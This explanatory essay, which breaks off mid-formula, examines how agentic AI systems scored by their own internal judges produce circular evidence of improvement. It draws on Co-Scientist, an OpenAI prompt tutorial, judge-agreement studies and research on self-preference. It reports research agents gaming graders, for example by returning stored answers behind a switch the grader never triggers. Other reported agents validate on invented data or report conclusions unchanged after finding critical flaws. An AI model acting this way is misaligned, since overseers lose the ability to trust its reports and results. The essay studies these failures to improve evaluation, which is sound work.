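# Circular evaluation: when agentic AI systems are scored by their own internal judges

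## Agentic systems and the judges built into them

An agentic system is software in which one or more AI models plan, act with tools and check results over many steps. Many such systems contain a judge, meaning any component that scores or accepts outputs, and their builders often cite the judge's scores as evidence that the system has improved. This evaluation is circular to the extent that the score depends on the system being tested. This matters in practice because the judge's score can rise without the work improving.

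Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), proposes scientific hypotheses using several agents that all run on Google's Gemini models. After a scientist enters a research goal, one agent drafts hypotheses, another criticizes them, a ranking agent compares them and picks winners, and an evolution agent rewrites them for further rounds. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as in chess, which rises with a win and falls with a loss. To test whether the system improves the longer it runs, Gottweis and colleagues took 203 research goals, divided each run into ten equal stretches and averaged the top ratings from each stretch. The ratings rose, and they present this as a measure of improving quality.

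The wins and losses behind those ratings came from the system's own tournament. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the rating is not based on ground truth, and they went further than many builders do. Independent experts, who did not know which AI system had produced which hypothesis, rated outputs on 11 biomedical problems, and laboratory experiments on cells confirmed some of the proposed leukemia drugs. Both are evidence that Co-Scientist can produce useful ideas. But the experts compared Co-Scientist with other AI systems, so their ratings don't show whether its later hypotheses beat its earlier ones.

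### Models, agents and judges

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Further training makes it follow instructions. On its own, it produces one answer and stops. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model together with a scaffold, which is the surrounding prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The scaffold runs the model in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a web search or an edit to a file, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. A builder can improve an agent by retraining the model or by changing the scaffold, sometimes just by rewording the prompt. Either way, something has to determine whether the new version is better.

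The simplest judge is a set of executable tests, code that checks whether a program runs or a required record exists in a database. A prompted model, known as "LLM-as-a-judge", is more flexible. It is an ordinary language model that scores an output against written criteria, called a rubric. A reward model is trained specifically to score outputs, usually on examples of which of two outputs somebody preferred. A critic or verifier agent has tools, so it can open files or click through a running application before giving a verdict. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes the trade-off between code and model-based graders. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Model-based graders can handle open-ended work, but their scores vary from run to run and need to be calibrated against human judgments.

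A judge is internal when it is part of the system it grades or steers that system's development. It can act at several points, including the revision of a single answer, where it decides when the work is finished. Anthropic sells this as a feature called outcomes. The customer writes a rubric, the agent produces a draft, and a grader checks the draft and lists the gaps. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the grader works from a separate context window (the text a model has as input) so that the agent's choices do not sway it, and the agent gets three rounds by default and twenty at most. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points in testing, but does not state what kind of grader measured the success. If that grader resembled the one inside the loop, part of the gain came from revising the work to satisfy a similar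 grader. One customer, the writing tool Spiral, returns only drafts that meet the grader's standard, so every draft its users receive necessarily has a passing score.

The reason for using a separate grader is self-preference. An engineer at Anthropic who built a similar loop for web design in 2026 found that agents tend to praise their own work even when a person would call it mediocre. The engineer also found it much easier to tune a separate judge to be skeptical than to make the designing agent self-critical. The judge's scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds before leveling off, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

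Judges also supply training data. The model writes several answers, the judge ranks them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind. In Constitutional AI, an early example that Ren and colleagues describe, a model criticizes and ranks outputs according to written principles. Those rankings train a preference model, whose scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Builders can also leave the model unchanged and use a judge's scores to search over versions of the system with different prompts or tools, keeping the version that scores best. After release, a judge can monitor the system's work for signs of decline. Builders reuse the same kind of judge across these jobs. For example, LangChain, which makes software for building agents, documents model judges that score finished outputs in batches and similar judges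 that drive revisions while the agent runs.

### A published recipe

*Self-Evolving Agents*, a tutorial that OpenAI published with the consultancy Bain in November 2025, is a good guide to ordinary practice because it includes its code and results (Kwatra, Maguranis et al., 2025). In the tutorial, an agent summarizes sections of a drug filing and improves its own prompt. Four graders score each summary from 0 to 1. Three are calculations: the share of the section's chemical names that appear exactly in the summary, the closeness of the summary to 100 words, and the numerical similarity of its text to the source. The fourth is GPT-4.1, a language model, with a rubric about preserving technical facts.

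A summary passes if three of the four graders accept it or if the average score reaches 0.85. If it fails, another model rewrites the prompt using the graders' feedback and the agent tries again, up to three attempts per section. At the end, the loop keeps the prompt with the highest total score.

The printed log is weaker evidence that the self-evolving prompt worked than Kwatra and colleagues claim. The original prompt averaged 0.805 on the one section it summarized, and the final prompt averaged 0.802 on three other sections. The loop never tried both on the same section, so these numbers don't show which is better. The final prompt passed two sections with averages of 0.737 and 0.750, below the 0.805 with which the original had failed, because three graders accepted those summaries. The selection rule also adds scores instead of averaging them, so it favors whichever prompt ran on the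 most sections.

Oddly, the winning prompt tells the summarizer not to paraphrase or summarize, and to produce an output "identical in informational content and structure to the input". A copy of the source would score well on chemical names and similarity, and probably with GPT-4.1 too, but poorly on length. The log does not break the scores down by grader, but the average is exactly 0.750, which three perfect scores and a zero would produce.

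This is a teaching example on five sections, and Kwatra and colleagues warn that the method risks overfitting to the graders' immediate feedback. They recommend human approval of new prompts in real use. Still, they use the same judge to decide when to stop, choose which version to keep, and provide the evidence of success, and they suggest a similar framework for monitoring agents in production.

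### Why builders use internal judges

Developers build model judges into agentic systems partly to save money and time. Kwatra and colleagues recommend a model judge during development because it gives fast feedback without taking up experts' time, and a loop that scores every draft of every version needs far more verdicts than a team of experts could supply. Developers also use model judges because much agent work has no answer key. A unit test can check whether a function returns the right number, but there is no such test for a good market report or a pleasing web page. Ren and colleagues note that a substantial share of agent tasks lacks formal criteria of success, so people or model judges have to grade them.

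In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, a 2025 paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues made the best-known case for having agents grade other agents. They argue that grading only the final result doesn't show where a long task went wrong, while human review of every step is prohibitively expensive. They suggest that an agent with access to the files could do that review cheaply.

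To test this, Zhuge and colleagues wrote DevAI, a benchmark of 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements, and ran three open-source coding systems on it, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands. Three human experts spent about 58 hours checking which requirements each system had met, then another 28.5 hours debating until they reached a consensus. The figures below show the share of requirements on which each judge agreed with that consensus when the AI judges had no hand-collected record of the systems' actions. Zhuge and colleagues consider such records nearly impossible to obtain in practice. The last row is calculated from the share of requirements that the experts found unmet.

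| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model judge | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Agent judge | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Single human expert (average) | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority vote of the three experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Answering "not met" every time | 77.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |

The paper summarizes this as about 90% agreement for the agent judge and 70% for a plain model judge. The agent judge did about as well as a single expert, and if anything the comparison favors the experts, because they had helped form the consensus. The agent judge cost $30.58 and took 118 minutes, while the human evaluation took 86.5 hours and would have cost $1,297.50 at $15 an hour. Most of the agent judge's advantage in agreement came from access to the work. When judging OpenHands, a stripped-down version that only answered whether a requirement was met agreed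 with the experts 65% of the time. Adding a map of the project's files raised that to 76%, adding the ability to read them raised it to 82%, and adding the ability to locate the relevant ones raised it to 90%.

The coding systems in these results ran on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and none of them completed more than one of the 55 tasks. Current models would do much better, both as agents and as judges. But an agreement figure still needs to be compared with the score a judge would get by rejecting everything. On OpenHands, the plain judge's 60% is barely better than that.

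A judge that agrees closely with experts overall can still misjudge the gap between two systems, which matters to a builder choosing between versions of a system. The experts found that GPT-Pilot met 44.8% of requirements and OpenHands met 42.9%. The agent judge put them at 53.0% and 42.6%, widening the gap from about two points to about ten.

Zhuge and colleagues could find the agent judge's errors because they had a human consensus to compare its verdicts with. A builder who adopts an agent judge to save 86 hours of expert time will usually have no such consensus. Zhuge and colleagues also look forward to a cycle in which the judge and the agents it grades improve each other, but they warn in their impact statement that errors may spread unchecked if the judge's reasoning is flawed.

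### Development signal and audit

Using an internal judge is reasonable, but problems start when the same score both guides development and serves as the final evaluation. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call the score that guides choices during development the development signal, and they reserve the word audit for an evaluation that played no part in those choices. An audit needs both tasks that nobody used to select a change and a grader that does not share the development judge's systematic errors, so running the old judge on new tasks is not enough.

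In the last part of the OpenAI tutorial, Kwatra and colleagues switch to a more elaborate prompt optimizer. They describe the prompts as trained on one dataset and validated on another, but in the code the validation set is the first tenth of the training set, and the same four graders score both. Ren and colleagues specifically advise against using the same graders for training and validation. They warn that if one judge drives the updates and also reports the results, the system will probably adapt to that judge's biases, so the final report should come from a different judge or a different rubric. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of self-improving systems and found that 60% reported results on tasks that had played no part in selection.

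The audit required also depends on the claim being made. Chen and colleagues separate product claims, about the finished system, from process claims, about the procedure that produced it. "This agent is better than the one we started with" is a product claim, and one good audit of both agents can support it. "Every round makes it better" is a process claim and requires an audited score for each round, on the same tasks. To claim that the system has become better at improving itself, a builder would have to give the earlier and later improvement procedures the same starting system and budget, then audit what each produces.

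Co-Scientist's laboratory results support the claim that the system can propose drugs worth testing. The rising Elo curve concerns a separate claim, that more computation keeps improving the hypotheses. A direct test of this second claim would be to show experts unlabeled early and late hypotheses for the same goals and ask which they prefer.

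## When a system's score for itself is circular

Co-Scientist's Elo curve may have risen because its hypotheses improved or because its agents became better at producing the kind of hypothesis that the ranking agent ranks highly. A claim of improvement is circular to the extent that its evidence would look the same whether true performance rose or only the fit between the system and its judge did. True performance means the quality that the claim is about, such as the share of hypotheses that would survive a laboratory test.

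Some arithmetic makes this more exact. Take a judge that accepts or rejects each output. Let q be the share of outputs that really are good, t the judge's true-positive rate (the share of good outputs that it accepts) and f its false-positive rate (the share of bad outputs that it accepts). The score s, the share of all outputs that the judge accepts, is then

s = qt + (1 − q)f

If half the outputs are good, and the judge accepts 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, the system scores 55%. Suppose a new version scores 65%. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, the share of good outputs rose from 50% to about 64%. But the new version's bad outputs may just be more persuasive. If the judge now accepts 40% of them, the score is also 65%, with no more good outputs than before. Finding out which happened requires measuring the judge's error rates on the new version's outputs, using a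 source of right answers other than the judge.

A judge can be inaccurate without making a claim of improvement circular. If it accepts 20% of the bad outputs from every version of the system, and a higher, equally constant share of the good ones, the score may be too high, but a rise still means better work. A rise is no longer reliable evidence of improvement when a change to the system also changes the judge's error rates.

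A likelihood ratio can express how circular a claim of improvement is. The ratio is the probability of the observed rise in the system's score for itself if its performance improved, divided by the probability of the same rise if only its fit to its internal judge improved. At a ratio of 1 the claim is entirely circular, and the higher the ratio, the less circular it is.

Whether a score is circular doesn't depend on who owns the judge. If a company writes its own code to check whether a refund reached a customer's account, the evidence is hardly circular. But a judge from an outside supplier gives circular evidence once the company has tuned fifty versions of its agent against that judge's scores.

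### The driver and the fuel gauge

Philosophers have studied a purer form of the problem, in which someone uses a source of information to show that the same source is reliable. The best-known example comes from Jonathan Vogel and is retold in Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. When it reads "F", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the reading was correct. After many days of this, the gauge has a perfect record, and she concludes that it is reliable.

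Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel meant it as an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge works, so a reliabilist has to accept each of her steps, but she has plainly learned nothing about the gauge. According to Titelbaum, Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same thing happens in any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think the source reliable. Requiring such a reason first also raises a problem. *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen 2010) begins with the old worry that we need to know perception is reliable before we can trust it, but need perception to find that out.

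Titelbaum's own diagnosis is that Roxanne is conducting a "no-lose investigation". An investigation of a claim is no-lose if it meets three conditions:

1. The investigator does not yet have justification for the claim.
2. She knows in advance that the investigation will not give her justification for denying it.
3. She knows in advance that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify it.

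Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who has heard that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests, truthfully if the rumor is right and with convincing inventions if it is wrong. The jester obeys. It would be absurd for the king to treat the stories as confirming the rumor, even if they are all true, because he arranged to hear such stories either way. Titelbaum connects this to Karl Popper's principle that a theory is testable only if it is falsifiable.

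Some evaluation loops come close to the king's arrangement. The passing scores of Spiral's drafts are one example. Another is a search that always keeps the highest-scoring version so far, so its best score cannot go down.

The obvious way for Roxanne to check her fuel gauge is with a dipstick. Titelbaum points out that philosophers have said little about what makes the dipstick an independent check. He suggests that part of the answer is that she would notice a negative result, such as the dipstick coming out dry while the gauge reads full.

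Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, is more forgiving. He considers how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to use its track record, by checking a large sample of perceptual beliefs and finding that, say, 97% are true. But to check whether there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, somebody has to look, or look at a photograph. Anyone who accepts the argument's premises is therefore already trusting perception in practice. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. The argument is not logically circular, because its conclusion is not one of its premises.

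He argues that the circularity need not stop the argument from justifying its conclusion. If perception can justify beliefs without prior proof that it is reliable, the premises are justified and support the conclusion. But the argument cannot rationally persuade someone who really doubts perception, since that person will not grant the premises.

This defense does little to help a company that publishes its own judge's scores. The company's readers often have no prior reason to trust the judge, and Alston thinks such an argument cannot persuade people in that position. He is also writing about what he calls basic sources, such as perception, where any good argument for the source's reliability must rely on the source itself. But human experts, users or a database can usually provide an independent check on a judge in an agentic system.

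### The argument against self-graded improvement

The philosophical cases suggest an argument about AI systems, which can be set out in steps:

1. The judge gives the new version a higher score than the old one.
2. The same judge guided the changes that produced the new version.
3. Changes guided by a judge can raise its score by improving the work, or by producing more of what the judge wrongly accepts.
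4. The score looks the same either way.
5. Therefore the higher score does not show, on its own, that the work improved.

Sometimes step 1 already fails, as it did in OpenAI's tutorial, where the two prompts' scores were not comparable.

Judges also vary in how much they guide the system. A judge that picks the better of two finished versions makes one choice, while a reward model in reinforcement learning shapes the system through many small updates. A claim can be circular even if the judge didn't guide the system at all. If a builder replaces the agent's model with the judge's model, the score may rise because the two now make the same mistakes.

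I think most of the real disagreement is about step 3.

If the judge makes no mistakes on the outputs the system can produce, fit cannot rise unless quality does too. Defenders of internal judges often expect few mistakes because they think checking work is easier than producing it. Whether they are right depends on the judge, so a builder has to measure how often the judge is wrong.

The score alone looks the same whether the system improved or only came to fit its judge better, but a builder often has other evidence. If the change repaired a broken file reader and the whole gain came on tasks that involve files, a better fit with the judge is an unlikely explanation. Experts can also label a sample of old and new outputs to see whether the judge's false-positive rate changed. A circular score does not imply that the system failed to improve, or that its builder should stop using the judge.

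A rise in a system's score for itself is some evidence that the work improved, because many changes lower the score. Suppose a builder gives a change a 30% chance of improving the work, a 30% chance of improving only the fit with the judge, and a 40% chance of doing neither. The score rises 90% of the time if the work or the fit improves, and 10% of the time otherwise. After seeing a rise, the builder should raise the chance that the work improved from 30% to 47%, but the chance that only the fit improved also rises to 47%. More evidence of the same kind can push both figures toward 50% but will never put one ahead of the other, whereas even a small comparison by experts could.

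A bad result in a system's self-evaluation also has to affect what the system does or reports. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to eight combinations of model and scaffold, and used an AI judge with access to all the files to look for flaws in the 800 runs. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. One agent reported that its simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load had beaten a neural network by 22.4%, although in its own review section it had described the network as almost certainly broken and the headline result as "uninterpretable". The exact percentage of runs with this flaw is uncertain, because Fei and colleagues checked their judge against experts on only 50 runs and did not report its accuracy for each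 type of flaw.

### Thermometers without a standard

A more general objection is that every measurement ultimately depends on trusting some instrument, so it is unfair to single out AI judges. The history of the thermometer is a good test of this objection, because early users had no true temperatures to check their readings against. According to NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, by the philosopher Hasok Chang, you can't infer temperature from a liquid's volume without knowing how the volume depends on temperature, and you can't discover that without already being able to measure temperature. Readings also depended on the liquid. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one 26.

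In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, which he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When the air thermometer read 350°C, two mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass read 360.5°C and 354°C. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other, even when they contained air at different densities. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* notes that Regnault had shown the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals, but not that it was correct.

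Regnault even used a mercury thermometer inside his air thermometer, to correct for the air in its thin connecting tubes. Chang considers this legitimate, partly because the tubes held so little air that an error there would barely change the final reading. Everyone has to trust some instrument, but it matters how much the result depends on it and whether a fault would show up. Regnault's procedure could expose a bad thermometer, and it did. When the same judge is used to guide a system's development and score the result, a fault in the judge can raise the score without leaving any other sign.

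Comparability has its own weakness, since two judges with the same fault will agree. Judges that run on similar models may share many faults.

Chang also argues that imperfect instruments can help to correct themselves. His example, in NYU's notes on the later chapters, is that he can see the scratches on his glasses while wearing them. Developers can similarly use a flawed judge to find suspicious outputs, examine those outputs by hand and repair the judge. Norton makes the broader point, in the chapter *Circularity*, that some circularities are benign, so anyone who finds one still has to check whether anything in the process could have disagreed with the judge.

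### Problems that resemble circularity

Data leakage means that information about the test's answers reaches the system. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to learn from examples how to solve a differential equation. The task's instructions happened to state the exact solution, sin(πx), so the agent submitted that formula and never read the training data. The grader correctly measured an error near zero, but the result is no evidence that the agent can learn from data.

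Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting flaws in how it is computed. It is a behavior of the system, while circularity is a property of the evidence for a claim. If a model learns to exploit its judge in training and then does badly in an audit, the audit's result is not circular. A claim that relies only on the system's own judge is circular even if the system did honest work throughout, because the score would have looked the same if the work had been dishonest. Fei and colleagues list "circular validation" and fitting the grader as separate failures. In one case of fitting the grader, an agent submitted a program that returned a stored answer and put the real search behind a switch that the grader never turned on.

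Self-preference is a model's tendency to overrate its own or similar models' outputs. If it inflates every version's score by the same amount, the difference between versions is still informative. A judge that runs on a model unrelated to the agent's may not have this bias, but fifty rounds of tuning the agent against that judge can still make its final score circular.

Circularity is different from conflict of interest, which concerns motives. A drug company that pays for a properly blinded trial has a conflict of interest, but the trial's evidence is not circular. If a student researcher grades an agent with the same judge that was used to train the agent, the evidence is circular even if the researcher has nothing to gain.

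### Proof checkers and self-written tests

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An agent can submit thousands of attempts and learn from each rejection, so the checker influences the agent as much as any judge could. Its verdicts are still barely circular because, apart from software bugs, it never accepts an invalid proof, however long the agent searches, so the agent can get more proofs accepted only by finding more valid ones.

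That holds for the formal statement the checker receives. If the agent also translated the theorem from ordinary mathematics into the checker's language, it may have proved something easier than the original. The proof of the formal statement is still secure, but whether it solves the original problem depends on the translation, which the checker did not examine.

Tests that a coding agent writes for its own program are weaker evidence, although they also run as code. If a customer wants invoices to fall due after 30 business days and the agent takes this to mean 30 calendar days, it will probably build the same mistake into both the program and the test, and the test will pass. Such tests still catch crashes and places where the program departs from what the agent intended. A reviewer can find tests that check too little by planting errors in the program and seeing whether the tests fail.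 To catch the misread invoice rule, though, somebody has to write a test from the customer's request without relying on the agent's interpretation.

### One model as search engine and grader

Researchers can measure circularity unusually clearly in search engines because they have human labels to compare with. They evaluate a search engine using relevance labels, which record how well each document answers a query. People used to supply these labels, but language models now often do. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raised the question of why a model that judges relevance well should not also rank the documents. The paper answered that search engines need small, fast models, whereas a judge can be larger and slower and may have facts about the query that the ranker lacks.

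*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) tests what happens when the same model ranks search results and judges them. It uses data from a 2024 track of TREC, a long-running evaluation campaign for search systems, whose organizers had graded the entries with a model judge called Umbrela. Clarke and Dietz reordered each system's results using Umbrela's labels, then scored the new rankings with NDCG, which reaches 1 when the documents are in the ideal order, with the most relevant first. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

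*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) reports that the reordering also improved results under human assessment, and considers this a good reason to use such a judge inside a search engine. True performance and fit to the judge both rose, and separating them required human labels. The paper compares the circular score to defining the top ten results of BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, as the relevant ones, and then finding that BM25 has a perfect top ten. It recommends against evaluating a system with any procedure that the system may contain, or with a closely related one.

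A search engine's score can be circular even if its developers don't own the judge or have its labels. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes an entry that Clarke and Dietz built by imitating the process behind the automatic labels. The entry consistently did better under automatic evaluation than under human evaluation.

Researchers still dispute how different the judge has to be from the ranker. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) took three families of models designed to reorder search results and used them as judges. They beat Umbrela in around 40% to 50% of cases, which supports Clarke and Dietz's view that ranking and judging are fundamentally the same task. Calling one model a ranker and another a judge therefore does little to prevent circularity. The 2023 defense works better when the judge has information that the ranker lacks, such as a list of facts that a good answer must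 contain.

### Co-Scientist's ratings and known answers

Gottweis and colleagues at Google checked Co-Scientist's Elo ratings against an anchor, a fixed outside reference. Each research goal they gave the system was a question from GPQA diamond, a set of very difficult science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings tended to be correct more often, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. The ratings could have failed this check, so the result is evidence that they track correctness.

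Easy questions could explain part of the pattern if they get both high ratings and correct answers. Gottweis and colleagues also calculated how accurately the underlying Gemini 2.0 models answered the questions in each rating band, which helps separate the system's contribution from the questions' difficulty. The contribution of the ratings themselves depends on how far 78.4% exceeds the accuracy of an answer picked at random from the same run.

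The check makes the ratings less circular for questions that have a fixed answer. Extending it to new hypotheses assumes that the ranking agent can identify a promising leukemia treatment as reliably as the right answer to an exam question. The claim about longer runs also assumes that the ratings stay reliable as the evolution agent keeps rewriting hypotheses for the ranking agent to rate. Later hypotheses may contain more of whatever the ranking agent overvalues, so ratings could keep rising after the hypotheses have stopped improving, even if the same agent sorts exam answers correctly.

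### Results computed on invented data

Research agents can produce circular evidence without any model acting as a judge. Fei and colleagues describe circular validation as validating on material that cannot fail. They found this or a similar shortcut in 69.0% of their 800 runs, and it was among the ten most common failures for every model.

Suppose a research agent proposes that a blood marker predicts a disease, but has no patient data. It writes a generative model, a program that produces artificial patients, and reports that the marker predicts disease among them with an AUC of 0.71. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the program draws marker values for sick and healthy patients from two bell curves of equal width, with centers 0.78 standard deviations apart,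 an AUC of about 0.71 follows mathematically, so the agent set the result when it chose that distance. The figure still looks credible because it is so modest.

Such a simulation is useful for checking that the analysis code works, or for estimating how many patients a study would need if the effect were that large. It provides no evidence that the marker predicts disease, because the AUC would be 0.71 whether or not it does. Fei and colleagues argue that adding another score would only give agents a new target, and that the remedy is a check the agent does not control. Here that would mean measuring the marker in real patients, where the agent cannot set how far apart the two groups are.

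## Errors that a judge shares with the system it grades

A judge can overrate a system before anyone has tuned the system against it, especially if the two run on the same model.

When a judge scores its own model's output too highly, it may be favoring text from that model, which is called self-preference. Or it may have no such bias and miss a mistake that it would have made too. Researchers have found it hard to tell these two causes apart.

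### Measuring self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that a model's preference for its own news summaries correlated with its ability to recognize them. But a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) addresses this by using tasks with known answers. Stronger models favored their own answers more, and much of that preference was for correct answers. Harmful preference, where a judge favors its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions that the judge handled badly.

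In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether self-preference disappears when the criteria leave no room for taste. They used twelve models as both writers and judges. Some tasks had instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. Others were programming problems, where the judge had to say whether code met each of 5,685 tests. For each judge, Pombal and colleagues divided the false-positive rate on its own failures by the average rate on unrelated models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

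On the programming problems, eight of the twelve judges had ratios reliably above 1. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. The effect was much weaker on the simpler instructions, where only two judges had a statistically significant ratio above 1.

GPT-5 had a high ratio even though it was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge can have a high ratio while making few errors. For example, one that accepts 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of everyone else's has a ratio of 20. Difficulty could also explain part of GPT-5's ratio, because GPT-5 tends to fail on harder problems, where any judge would struggle. But when Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge, its ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. The evidence of self-preference is weaker for GPT-oss-120B, a smaller OpenAI model. Its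 ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group, which is indistinguishable from no self-preference.

Pombal and colleagues also studied medical conversations, using more subjective criteria. After adjusting for how high each judge's scores usually were, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. The Llama models showed no such pattern. These figures are less certain than the ones for code because the reference was a majority vote of five AI judges.

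Hiding which model wrote an answer does not seem to do much to reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which concerns medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Telling the judges which model had written each answer unexpectedly reduced this bias, but only by about 8%. Removing the rubric did not weaken it.

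### Recognition and familiarity

A judge could favor its own answers, even when they are unlabeled, if it recognizes its own style. Another explanation is that a language model assigns probabilities to text and may give higher marks to wording it would have been likely to produce itself. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* takes the second view.

If familiarity were the main cause, self-preference should be strongest for text with low perplexity, meaning text to which the judge assigns high probability. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to a judge's ability to recognize its own text, and to the length of the output, than to perplexity. This is some evidence that recognition contributes to self-preference, but it is only a correlation. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that response style and post-training data (data from the later stages of training) influence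 self-preference. A distinctive style could make text both more familiar and easier to recognize, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

### What remains after controlling for difficulty

Much of what looks like self-preference may come from hard questions. A model that answered a question wrongly will probably also struggle to judge other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation in three steps:

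1. They collected questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and measured the probability that the judge picked its own answer anyway.
2. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question, one that was also worse than the reference, and measured the probability again.
3. They subtracted the second probability from the first. Only the difference counts as self-preference.

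On a set of only 20 math problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a 54% chance of picking its own wrong answer and a 34% chance of picking another model's, a self-preference of 20 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B picked its own wrong answers 31% of the time and other models' 36% of the time. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported exceeded this control, the rate of picking other models' wrong answers.

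The control reversed the 2024 result on news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points more likely to pick another model's inferior summary than their own. But GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so the reversal depends partly on its judgments. Roytburg and colleagues do not dispute that self-preference exists, and some larger models in their tests still clearly showed it.

This finding is reassuring for anyone worried that models deliberately favor themselves, but less so for a builder who uses the same model as agent and judge. Take an agent that fails 100 of 1,000 questions. Suppose a judge accepts half of the wrong answers to questions it could not answer itself and 5% of the wrong answers to other questions, regardless of which model wrote them. If the judge runs on the agent's model and fails the same 100 questions, it will accept 50 of the agent's wrong answers. A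 judge from an unrelated model that fails a random 100 questions will accept about 10. The first judge misses about five times as many errors, even though it has no self-preference.

The same reasoning applies to GPT-5's ratio of 20. Pombal and colleagues compared its verdicts on its own failures with its verdicts on other models' failures, which were often on different problems. Comparing failures on the same problem would probably lower the ratio. But if GPT-5 misunderstands a problem both when writing the program and when judging it, the builder gets a false pass whatever the cause.

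### Different models, similar mistakes

Using an unrelated model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the system it grades. To measure how similar two models' mistakes are, researchers have to allow for agreement by chance. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions, with independent errors, will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect, and their error consistency is 0.5.

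In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and taking each model's confidence into account. They then had nine judges mark other models' answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Accuracy explains part of this, because an accurate judge resembles other accurate models, but the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

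Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend. Some of the shared mistakes may be correct answers that a faulty answer key marked wrong, since good models would tend to agree on them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

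Judges of quite different designs can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested decision models, which are cheaper and faster than language-model judges, and found that the two kinds of judge made correlated errors. They agreed with each other more than with the human labels. This might come from similar training, an overly literal reading of the rubric or a tendency to avoid top marks, but the data could not separate these causes. If the human raters followed conventions missing from the rubric, every judge would miss them, however different its training.

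Models can also share errors through their training data. Most developers train on overlapping collections of text, so *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* warns that reserving one family of models for evaluation may not remove the bias. In 2025, Li and colleagues showed that a judge can also favor models trained on text that the judge generated, a more direct effect called preference leakage. A company might overlook this if it uses a large model to write training examples for a small one, then chooses the large model as its judge because it comes from a different developer. The small model would still have learned its style, and perhaps some of its mistakes, from the judge.

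### How shared errors distort an audit

Chen and colleagues offer a simple model of what happens when the judge that guided development and the grader in the audit share a bias. Let u be a system's true performance, and b the amount by which the development judge systematically overrates that system. Ignoring random noise,

development score = u + b

audit score = u + λb

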